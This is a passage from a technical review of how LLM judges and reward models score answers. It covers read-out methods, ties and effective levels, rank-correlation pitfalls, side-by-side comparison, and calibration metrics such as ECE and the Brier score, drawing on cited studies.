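| Selene-1 70B | 78 / 0.63 | 82 / 0.64 | 74 / 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 / 0.53 | 64 / 0.29 | 78 / 0.46 | 78 / 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 / 0.55 | 57 / 0.16 | 80 / 0.52 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76 / 0.62 | 71 / 0.52 | 80 / 0.61 | – |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 / 0.36 | 0 / – | 7 / 0.03 | 73 / 0.40 |

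For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, the expected score put 4 to 6 percent more of the pairs in the right order, but its correlation with the ratings was practically the same as the written digit's. This can happen because rounding to a whole number shifts a score by at most half a point, which has little effect on the correlation when answers range from terrible to excellent but hides any difference between two answers that both round to 8.

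The gain was larger with many candidates. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of them with GPT-5 mini's. Using the expected score instead of the written digit raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5 mini from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48.

The probability of "yes" did well on pairs for the Qwen judges, but for every judge it correlated less with the ratings than the written digit did. Girrbach and colleagues found that these probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. This is expected with a yes-or-no question, because a judge can be almost certain that both a decent answer and an excellent one are good, which puts both close to 1. The probability measures how sure the judge is that an answer is good, which is a poor measure of how good it is. Bunching doesn't change the order of the answers, so it does less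 harm when the task is to pick the better of two.

The probe has a similar weakness, probably because it learns from labels that are only good or bad. But it does not depend on careful labels. The researchers trained a second set of probes without any preference judgments, labeling all answers from strong models as good and all those from weak models as bad. Phi-4's probe from this set ordered 79 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 80 percent for the probe trained on preferences. On the 22-model ranking, the preference-trained probe was clearly better, at 0.43 against 0.33, but its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

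These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the read-out, because the prompts differ as well. The judge had to write detailed feedback before giving the written digit, but had to answer with a single number for the expected score. The printed prompt for the scale from 1 to 10 also mistakenly asks for a whole number between 1 and 5, despite describing ten levels, which may have worsened the written digit's results.

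Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* by taking the most likely score and the expected score from the same output. Across four judges and several ways of judging, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored answers one at a time without writing an explanation, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

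They also found that reasoning before the score reduces the benefit of using the expected score. Once a judge has written that an answer has two serious errors, it puts nearly all the probability on one digit, so the expected score is close to the written one. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution averaged 10 percent of the scale without reasoning and 4 percent with it. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning improved the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 percentage points on average, but that of the written digit by only 1.4. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models reason at much greater length before they answer. For those, averaging the scores from several complete runs may be a better way to recover the judge's uncertainty.

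### Why some judges fail under a new read-out

The expected score made all three Qwen judges worse, and Qwen3 32B fell from 75 to 57 percent of pairs. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities, but it may have a simpler cause. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so they write 10 as "1" followed by "0". If the software reads only the first token, it counts a 10 as a 1, and the best answers score below mediocre ones. This would explain why Qwen3 32B's expected scores correlated slightly negatively with human ratings on one collection (−0.11), and why Llama and Phi-4, which have a single token for "10", were unaffected. Wang, Zhang and Choi used a scale from 1 to 9, which avoids the problem.

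Prometheus did even worse, getting 0 and 7 percent of pairs right, when a coin toss would get 50 percent. It was trained to write feedback and then a score, and it did not follow prompts that asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no". Presumably it gave the requested tokens almost no probability, which left the software with no usable scores to compare. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge can make it unsuitable for other ways of scoring.

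That conclusion may be too broad. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi, using the expected score raised the same model's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0 to 75.2 percent when the model gave no explanation. They rescaled the probabilities of the possible scores to add up to one, so a score token could count even if some other token was far more likely. Prometheus's probabilities evidently contain useful information about quality. So do its activations, since the probe used them to get 73 percent of pairs right. The failure seems to come from the combination of prompt and software rather than from what the model can distinguish.

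### Adding up repeated scores

Repeated sampling suits DeepSeek's generative reward model, which always generates reasoning before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues add up eight scores, and the total can take 73 different values. The total is eight times the mean, so it is equivalent to the fourth read-out. The software also shuffles the order of the answers before each run, so any advantage from being listed first tends to average out.

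They measured accuracy at picking the best answer, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 67.9 |
| One run with greedy decoding | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 samples | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 samples | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 4 of 8 samples | 72.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 samples | 72.8 |

Using eight samples gained 2.7 points over one random sample. But a user who wants a single score would choose greedy decoding, and the gain over that was only 0.7 points for eight times the computation. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait need not be much longer. In the last two rows, a second reward model first discards the half of the assessments that it rates lowest. This filtering helped more than using four times as many samples did, but it requires another trained model.

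Random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 8 samples to 32 halves it. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the model makes most of the remaining mistakes consistently. The pattern was similar on questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, where accuracy was 59.5 percent with one sample, 60.3 percent with eight and 60.4 percent with 32. When the researchers gave the model the correct answer to compare against, its accuracy reached 91.6 percent in a single run. Its mistakes on these questions therefore came mostly from a lack of knowledge, which more samples did not fix.

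Most of these tests compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't show whether a total of 64 means the same for a poem as for a tax question. One smaller test comes closer, using a benchmark of single answers, some of which contain errors. The chance that a correct answer outscored a faulty one was 72.2 percent with greedy decoding and 74.4 percent with eight samples, so repeated sampling seems to help a little across prompts too.

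### Whether a continuous score is a calibrated one

Four of the five read-outs can produce scores between the whole numbers, but such scores are not necessarily better calibrated. Girrbach and colleagues come close to saying that they are. They point out that one can stretch and shift a continuous score without changing the order of the answers, and say that this "effectively solves the calibration issues" of whole-number ratings.

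Being able to shift a score does not tell anyone how far to shift it. Suppose people give an answer 6 out of 10 on average, while a judge's scores for it average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.55. We can write each score as

score = human average + bias + random error,

with a bias of 2. One sample is too high by 2, give or take 0.55. The mean of 32 samples is too high by 2, give or take 0.1, and the expected score is too high by exactly 2. Averaging has removed the random error and kept all of the bias, and the result looks more trustworthy than before because it no longer changes from run to run. Only human scores can reveal the bias. If it differs between essays and poems, a single shift won't correct both.

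If the token "8" has a probability of 0.7, the judge would write 8 in about 70 percent of runs, but this doesn't imply that 70 percent of people would give the answer an 8. Landesberg checked a similar claim for a judge that compared two answers. He grouped 490 pairs by the probability the judge gave to answer A winning, and compared each group's average probability with how often A won. In the lowest group, the average probability was 3 percent, but A won 31 percent of the time. The average error over the groups was 27 percentage points for token probabilities and 12 points when the judge stated a probability in words.

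An arithmetic error can put a continuous score on the wrong scale. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* for converting a score from the 100-point scale to the 5-point scale multiplies it by 4/99, so a perfect 100 becomes 4.04 and the lowest score, 1, becomes 0.04. The scores keep their order and resolution, but each is 0.96 too low. Subtracting 1 before the multiplication and adding 1 afterwards would fix this.

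Using the full distribution can improve predictions of what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Wang, Zhang and Choi predicted this share from the two answers' scores. With written digits, the prediction can only be everyone, no one or an even split. Expected scores allow predictions in between, and with GPT-4o as the judge they cut the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. But these predictions depend on the gap between the two scores, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

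The most direct evidence on absolute scores comes from *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), which compared the scores of six small open judges with human scores on summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts. Expected scores usually ranked the answers better than written digits did, but the judges' scores were poorly calibrated. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the human scores by an average of 0.18 to 0.22, both for single judges and for fixed combinations of judges. This equals 0.7 to 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

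Combining judges helped so little partly because they tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.78. If all six have errors of the same size, the typical error of their mean is √(0.78 + 0.22/6), or 90 percent, of a single judge's error. With an unlimited number of such judges, it would still be 88 percent. Averaging also wouldn't reduce any constant amount by which all the judges score too high, which the correlation doesn't measure.

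When judges have different biases, their average score depends on which judges one picks. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge both scored 2,070 runs of AI agents. After averaging over the runs of each agent configuration, the correlations between the two judges were between 0.95 and 0.99, so they almost agreed on which configurations were better. But Gemini gave higher scores on one measure and Qwen on another.

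In *JudgeMoE*, one method did bring the scores close to the human scale. A small network learned how much weight to give each judge on each answer, and the average gap between the combined scores and the human scores fell to 0.06. The network had trained on human scores from the same kinds of task.

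## How finely judge scores separate answers

A judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 may still give most of them one of a few scores. When two answers tie, a system that has to choose between them picks at random. How often ties occur depends on the rating format, the judge and how similar the answers are. Ties are easy to overlook because a common measure of rank agreement partly hides them.

### Counting ties and levels

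The simplest measure of resolution is the number of distinct values a judge uses. It can mislead, because a score that the judge gives once counts as much as a score it gives a thousand times. The tie rate does not have this problem. It is the share of answer pairs that receive the same score, so if p(k) is the share of answers with score k, then

tie rate = Σ p(k)².

Suppose a judge gives half of all answers an 80, a quarter a 70 and a quarter a 90. The tie rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score, is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The number of effective levels is one divided by the tie rate, or about 2.7. A judge that used k scores equally often would have a tie rate of 1/k, so these three scores separate answers about as well as 2.7 equally used ones would. If the judge also gave one answer in a thousand an 83, the number of distinct scores would rise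 to four, but the number of effective levels would stay at about 2.7.

The tie rate also depends on which answers are compared. Answers to the same prompt tend to be more alike than answers to different prompts, so they tie more often. The tie rate over the whole pool matters when filtering a training set, while the tie rate within each prompt matters when picking the best of several drafts.

Two answers can deserve the same score. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) report that when expert translators rated different machine translations of the same text, 42 to 53 percent of the pairs tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave equal scores to 47 to 70 percent of pairs. Two models trained to predict a continuous quality score did so for about 1 percent or less, so they gave different scores to many translations that the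 experts considered equally good.

Scalar reward models have the same weakness, since they rarely give two texts the same score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other. The model that led the benchmark overall scored 81 out of 100 on this part, and a smaller model from the same series scored 67. A low tie rate is therefore a strength in a judge only if the differences between its scores match real differences in quality.

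### Ties in rank correlations

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every pair of answers. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the reference order the same way, D the number they order in opposite ways, and N the number of all pairs. The two common versions are

tau-a = (C − D) / N

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − J)(N − R)),

where J is the number of pairs the judge ties and R the number the reference ties. Without ties, the two versions are equal.

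In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) give an example with three answers whose true order, from best to worst, is a, b, c. A binary judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Although both values are high, a system that uses this judge to find the best answer has to choose between a and b at random, so it picks a only half the time.

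Tau-a equals the average tau from breaking the tie at random. The two possible orders are a, b, c, with a tau of 1, and b, a, c, with a tau of 1/3, so tau-a is 2/3. Tau-b is higher because the tie makes its denominator smaller.

Another flaw of averaging tau-b is that the average can rise when scores become coarser. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero, and evaluators usually leave that prompt out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one translation metric's scores into a few equally wide bands, its average tau-b rose by a large margin because many of the hardest cases became complete ties and dropped out. They recommend reporting the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties.

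Even tau-a does not directly measure success at picking the best answer. A judge that produces the order a, c, b has a tau of only 1/3 but picks a every time. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge's highest-scored answer is the best one, with ties broken at random. It treats a near miss and a terrible choice alike, so Landesberg also reports recovery, which measures how much quality the judge's choices gain:

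recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks),

where each term is an average quality. If random picks average 0.70, the best answers 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.72, recovery is 20 percent.

### Five formats on the same answers

Gondara and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tested how much the rating format matters when someone uses a judge to select training data. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers with ratings by GPT-4. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B) scored every answer in five formats:

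- accept or reject;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt, called the anchor;
- a tournament in which each answer meets every other answer to the prompt.

The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, using greedy decoding. The reference ratings came from GPT-4, so the last three columns below measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. Each cell gives the range over the three judges.

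| Format | Tie rate, whole pool | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 0.46–0.55 | 0.16–0.22 | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 0.36–0.53 | 0.22–0.34 | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 0.40–0.52 | 0.30–0.40 | 54–62% |
| Anchor | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 0.13–0.40 | 0.09–0.32 | 40–53% |
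| Tournament | 4–7% | 14–28 | 4–10% | 0.04–0.34 | 0.04–0.30 | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but it gave only two to three times as many effective levels. The judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 values and mostly chose multiples of five, which made up 75 percent of Nemotron's scores, 96 percent of Qwen's and nearly all of DeepSeek's. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) accounted for 70 percent of DeepSeek's ratings. An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), found the same preference for round numbers in 64,000 scores from 1 to 100, with peaks at 60, 70, 80 and 90.

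The results also show why effective levels are a better measure than distinct values. When the researchers kept only a random third of the answers, DeepSeek's distinct values fell from 37 to 28 because rare scores dropped out, but its effective levels stayed at 7.0.

For DeepSeek, accept/reject was the best of the five formats by tau-b and the worst by tau-a. Anyone who chose a format by tau-b would have picked the one that left the top choice to chance on 78 percent of prompts. With the 0–100 scale, DeepSeek's top-1 accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for accept/reject. (Random selection would score 36 percent, because many prompts have more than one top-rated answer.)

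The tournament had by far the most effective levels, but it ranked answers less accurately than the 0–100 scores did. One reason is that the judges favoured answers for their position in the prompt. When the researchers had them compare an answer with itself, DeepSeek declared a tie in 96 percent of cases and Qwen in nearly 100 percent, but Nemotron did so in only 42 percent and otherwise tended to prefer the copy it saw first. The tournament always showed the answers in their listed order. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron's winner was the first-listed answer 67.5 percent of the time, when 25 percent would be expected if position had no effect. Its tournament scores had about 20 effective levels, but most of that resolution reflected the order of the list, and its top-1 accuracy was 38 percent, barely above random selection.

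### Models trained on the selected answers

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether a finer format leads to better training data. Using only DeepSeek's scores, they kept the highest-scored answer to each prompt and then the top 10, 25 or 50 percent of those. They also selected answers at random and by length. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, three times on each selection and three times on the full pool, producing 66 models. Four other judges compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated highest.

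Selecting the top 50 percent of answers by judge score beat random selection with the 1–5, 0–100 and anchor formats, by 4 to 11 percentage points of win rate according to all four evaluating judges. But no format beat another according to more than one of these judges.

The formats may still differ in quality, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points. The data are compatible with differences of 6 points or more, which is as much as many of the gains from selection itself. Accept/reject also did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluating judge and selection rate, and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11 of the 12. This is only weak evidence for the finer formats, because the four judges evaluated the same models. That leaves three separate comparisons, one for each selection rate, and three results in the same direction can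 easily happen by chance.

The formats selected very different answers. At the 10 percent rate, the selections of two formats shared on average only 2 percent of their combined answers, compared with about 1 percent for two random selections. Ties probably explain much of this. In the accept/reject format, DeepSeek accepted about half of all answers, so the "top" tenth was a random draw from the accepted answers. These different selections still led to similar models, which suggests that a small model gains from avoiding bad answers, and that it matters less which good ones it gets.

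### Whether the format or the judge determines the ties

Gondara and colleagues conclude that the format determines how many ties the scores contain, almost independently of the judge. In their data, format accounts for 97 percent of the variation in tie rates and the judge for 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that some of this effect is built into the formats, because an accept/reject judge cannot have a tie rate below 50 percent, while a judge with 101 values could go as low as 1 percent. When they measured only how far each tie rate was above its minimum, format explained 54 percent of the variation. Another 41 percent depended on the combination of format and judge, which means that judges differ in how they use a given scale.

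Other studies found much larger differences between judges that used the same format. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, five correct and five wrong. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the scale. The two Qwen3 models scored most solutions near 10, and this tendency was stronger in the larger model.

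The larger Qwen model ranked solutions about as well as the GPT-OSS models, even though its scores clustered near the top. It scored a correct solution above a wrong one in 69.5 percent of cases (counting ties as half), compared with 71.4 percent for the larger GPT-OSS model and 69.0 percent for the smaller one. This may be because Son and colleagues averaged 64 runs for each solution, which can turn two scores near 10 into, say, 9.6 and 9.8. The difference was larger for the highest-scored solution, where ties do the most harm. That solution was correct on 67 and 72 percent of problems for the GPT-OSS models and on 61 and 63 percent for the Qwen models, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

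Landesberg had five judges score the same four answers to each of 500 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The tie rates here are for answers to the same prompt, and the effective levels are calculated from those rates.

| Judge | Tie rate | Effective levels | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 4.0 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 1.8 | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8% | 1.7 | 43.6% |
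| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 1.7 | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 1.6 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 tied less than half as often as the other judges, even though all used the same format. The table also shows that the tie rate alone does not determine how useful a judge is. Claude and Llama tied about equally often, but Claude's recovery was two and a half times Llama's because Claude was right more often when it gave answers different scores.

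Judges can also make poor use of a short scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that one judge gave the top score on a scale from 1 to 5 in 78.9 percent of evaluations, and that relabelling the scale changed which score it gave most often. The 78.9 percent figure implies a tie rate of at least 62 percent, or at most 1.6 effective levels, compared with 3.3 to 4.2 for the judges in Gondara's study. Some of these top scores may be justified, since the test included mathematics and coding tasks, on which many answers may have been correct. In *RankJudge* (2026), judges rated pairs of conversations, one of which had a deliberate flaw. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than 4 points higher, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher.

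The format therefore limits how finely a judge can separate answers, but judges differ a lot in how close they come to that limit. The three judges in Gondara's study may have been alike in this respect only by chance.

### The cost of ties in best-of-four selection

Landesberg's main experiment measured how well GPT-5's scores identify the best of four answers. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The answers came from two sizes of Llama. Two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions, so those two were often similar. GPT-5 gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation.

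Over all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many developers would consider acceptable. To see how well the scores separate answers to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores and from the ratings, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some prompts are hard for every model, and the judge and the reference both gave low marks to all the answers to them. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference ratings.

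The judge's picks had a recovery of 21 percent. The judge chose the best of four answers on 31.6 percent of prompts, not much more than the 25 percent expected from random choice.

A short calculation shows what recovery to expect from a correlation of 0.27. Suppose the answers' true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is

S = ρ · quality + √(1 − ρ²) · noise,

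where the noise follows the same distribution. S then also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with quality is ρ. An answer with score S has an expected quality of ρS. The highest of four scores is on average as large as the highest of four qualities, so the picked answer has on average ρ times the quality of the best one. Random picks average zero, so recovery equals ρ, or 27 percent here. The actual figure was six points lower, and Landesberg attributes the difference mainly to ties. But ties probably cost more than six points, because they also lower the correlation that goes into the calculation.

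In a simulation, Landesberg varied the number of possible scores while holding the judge's noise constant. Recovery was 57.6 percent with continuous scores, 54.9 percent with 20 values, 51.1 percent with ten and 40.8 percent with five. He takes this to confirm that GPT-5's use of only about 20 values is a bottleneck, but the simulated loss from 20 values is less than three points. The larger problem is probably how unevenly GPT-5 used its values. It gave equal scores to 66.5 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, which corresponds to only 1.5 effective levels. The reference ratings were tied for 16.1 percent of pairs.

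Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaker carries information about which answer is better. At least two answers shared the top score on 99 percent of 500 sampled prompts. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer, this fell to 29 percent, but the judge's accuracy at picking the best answer rose by only three percentage points. He also fitted the scores of the five judges in the table above to the reference scale. A correction that preserves the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by 23 percent on average, but left recovery practically unchanged because answers with equal scores still had equal scores. Including answer length in the correction broke ties, and recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges then agreed with the reference less often on pairs with different scores.

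The results also depend heavily on which answers are included. Each prompt had a fifth answer, which a model was told to make unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

It is unclear whether the reference ratings came from people or from GPT-5. Landesberg took them from an earlier project, apparently the one described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where the reference labels came from the same version of GPT-5 that later served as the judge. If these are the same labels, the experiment measures agreement with a model and not with people. It would also be odd for GPT-5 to correlate at only 0.47 with its own ratings when GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on the smaller sample. This doubt affects the exact figures for GPT-5, but not the general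 finding that a good overall correlation can hide poor selection.

### What side-by-side comparison recovers

Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, once by scoring the answers separately and once by comparing them side by side, and found that it could often pick the better of two answers with equal scores.

| | Separate scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
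| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

With ties counted as half, agreement rose by 20 points, about 17 of which came from pairs with equal scores. GPT-5 was right 66 percent of the time on pairs whose reference ratings were close, and 94 percent of the time on pairs whose ratings were far apart. So it had given equal scores even to some answers that it could almost always tell apart.

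A test with a more objective reference supports the same conclusion. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of answers in which one uses information about the user appropriately and the other has a known error in its use of that information. When five judges scored the answers separately from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0 percent of pairs, and 35.9 percent tied. When they compared the answers side by side, they picked the right one 89.0 percent of the time. They must therefore have picked the right answer in at least 69 percent of the tied pairs, even if they got every untied pair right.

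Ties are also common when people prefer one output over the other. In *GenArena* (2026), a small vision-language model scored pairs of edited images with known human preferences. It gave both images the same score in 23.5 percent of the pairs and gave a higher score to the image people liked less in 18.2 percent.

A judge that has to name a winner will name one even when it detects no difference, so a low tie rate doesn't by itself show that the judge can tell the answers apart. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons with two small OpenAI models. On many questions where the two answers had almost the same average score, the winner often changed from one run to the next. The verdicts in Landesberg's test and in *PersEvalBench* are informative because they agree with a reference much more often than a coin toss would.

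Comparing answers did not always lead to better choices than scoring them separately. In a stricter test, Landesberg had judges choose among four answers either by scoring each one or by comparing all six possible pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini and 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2 percent with separate scores and 12.3 percent with comparisons. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 percent. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. One possible reason for the lower recovery is that adding up the results can bring back ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win against the other two. In a larger but less complete test on 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons.

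GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery of 80 percent on the 40 prompts, compared with 21 percent in the main experiment, and it is unclear why. Judging by the main experiment's error margin, chance could move a result from 40 prompts by about 25 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap. But 25 points is more than the 11-point difference between scoring and comparing, so the GPT-5 test does not settle which method is better for choosing among four answers.

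These experiments imply that judges can often detect differences in quality that their written scores don't show. The judge may assess a single answer fairly precisely and then round its score to a familiar number such as 85. Or it may detect the difference only when it sees both answers, for example because one mentions an exception that the other leaves out. Landesberg's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the judge saw both answers in one condition and only one in the other.

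If rounding is the problem, the expected score should recover much of the lost detail without a second answer. Gondara and colleagues note that the expected score would make even the accept/reject and 1–5 formats nearly continuous, so their tie rates apply only to greedy decoding. If the judge needs to see both answers, no method of reading its output for one answer will recover the difference. Rounding is probably at least part of the explanation, since the expected score improved the order for some of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, although these judges scored each answer separately.

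## How calibration is measured

A judge that rarely gives ties can still be poorly calibrated. To test calibration, an evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with a target outside the model. Three targets are common, and each suits different models.

| Target | Models one can test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that answer A beats answer B | scalar reward models, through the gap between two rewards; pairwise judges | people's choices between the same answers |
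| Probability that an answer or step is correct | outcome and process reward models; judges asked a yes-or-no question | checked answers, or the success rate of continued solutions |
| Rating on a human scale | pointwise judges and generative reward models that use that scale | people's ratings on the same scale |

Success on one target doesn't imply success on another. Without further work, only the first test applies to a reward model trained only on comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that an application that needs a probability from a single reward must add a separate calibration step.

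### Errors in predicted probabilities

Suppose a reward model predicts for 100 pairs of answers that people will prefer answer A with a probability of about 80 percent. If people prefer A in only 65 of those pairs, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such differences. It sorts n predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and computes

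ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |p_b − f_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, p_b is their average, and f_b is the share of them that came true.

For a scalar reward model, the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so a prediction that the first answer wins would come true every time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models, therefore counts each pair in both orders. If the model gives the preferred answer an 80 percent chance of winning, the pair counts once as an 80 percent prediction that came true and once as a 20 percent prediction that did not.

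A model that ignores the answers and always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts 70 percent for pairs of poems and for pairs of programs, but is right on 50 percent of the poem pairs and 90 percent of the program pairs. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero, although it is off by 20 points on both tasks. A model that is well calibrated on one collection may therefore be poorly calibrated on another with a different mix of tasks. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) accordingly defines calibration for a particular human population and a particular distribution of comparisons. The ECE also depends on how many bins the evaluator uses.

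The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the outcomes,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If events with a prediction of p happen with frequency c, their average contribution is

(p − c)² + c(1 − c).

If a model predicts probability p for events that happen with frequency c, its average Brier score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even when p equals c. A model that always predicts 60 percent, when the event happens 60 percent of the time, scores 0.24. A model that correctly predicts 90 percent for half the cases and 30 percent for the rest scores 0.15. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so only the Brier score shows that the second model is more useful. But because the Brier score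 combines both terms, a score of 0.2 may come from a miscalibrated model or from hard cases.

With one vote per pair, neither measure can distinguish between two cases where a model predicts a 75 percent preference for A. Three quarters of people might prefer A in every such pair, or everyone might agree on each pair and the model might be wrong about a quarter of them. Telling these cases apart requires several votes on the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard for a group of reward functions, requiring that for every pair, the share of functions that favour an answer should match the share of annotators who do.

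### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues measured the calibration of all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (ICML 2026). They left out the benchmark's prompts with several correct answers; each remaining prompt has four answers, one of them correct. They also excluded two models trained by quantile regression, because their outputs can't be interpreted as Bradley–Terry rewards.

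To turn four rewards into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. Each answer's chance of being the best is its share of the total strength. If strengths are exponentials of rewards, as in Bradley–Terry training, then

P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j).

Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give the first answer a probability of 71 percent and the others about 10 percent each. Thies and colleagues pooled the four predictions from every prompt, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and calculated the ECE.

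The formula in their appendix divides the raw rewards without exponentiating them first. Adding 10 to all four rewards in this example should make no difference, but with this formula it would lower the first answer's probability from 50 percent to 28 percent. A footnote in the paper mentions exponentiating a model's outputs, so the appendix may have left out this step. If the experiment did use the printed formula, its results would depend on each model's arbitrary zero point.

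Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, a relation Thies and colleagues call strong but imperfect. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score and, among individual categories, with Focus (detecting off-topic answers) and Safety. The correlation was weakest for Math and for following precise instructions. They suggest this is because answers can be partly on topic or partly safe, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well in math.

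For very confident models, the ECE follows directly from accuracy and adds no further information. Suppose a model's reward gaps are so large that it always gives one of the four answers nearly 100 percent and the other three nearly zero. If it picks the correct answer on a share a of the prompts, its top prediction is too high by 1 − a on average, and the other three are too low by (1 − a)/3. The ECE is then (1 − a)/2, which is 0.15 for a model with 70 percent accuracy and 0.05 for one with 90 percent. At the other extreme, a model that gives every answer 25 percent has an ECE of zero, because exactly one answer in four is correct.

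Multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same positive number changes its ECE but not its accuracy. The gaps between rewards partly reflect how long training lasted, so rescaling may easily remove some of the differences in calibration. The benchmark's target also differs from the one in preference training. A model that correctly predicts that 75 percent of people would choose the correct answer counts as underconfident on the benchmark, because that answer is correct every time.

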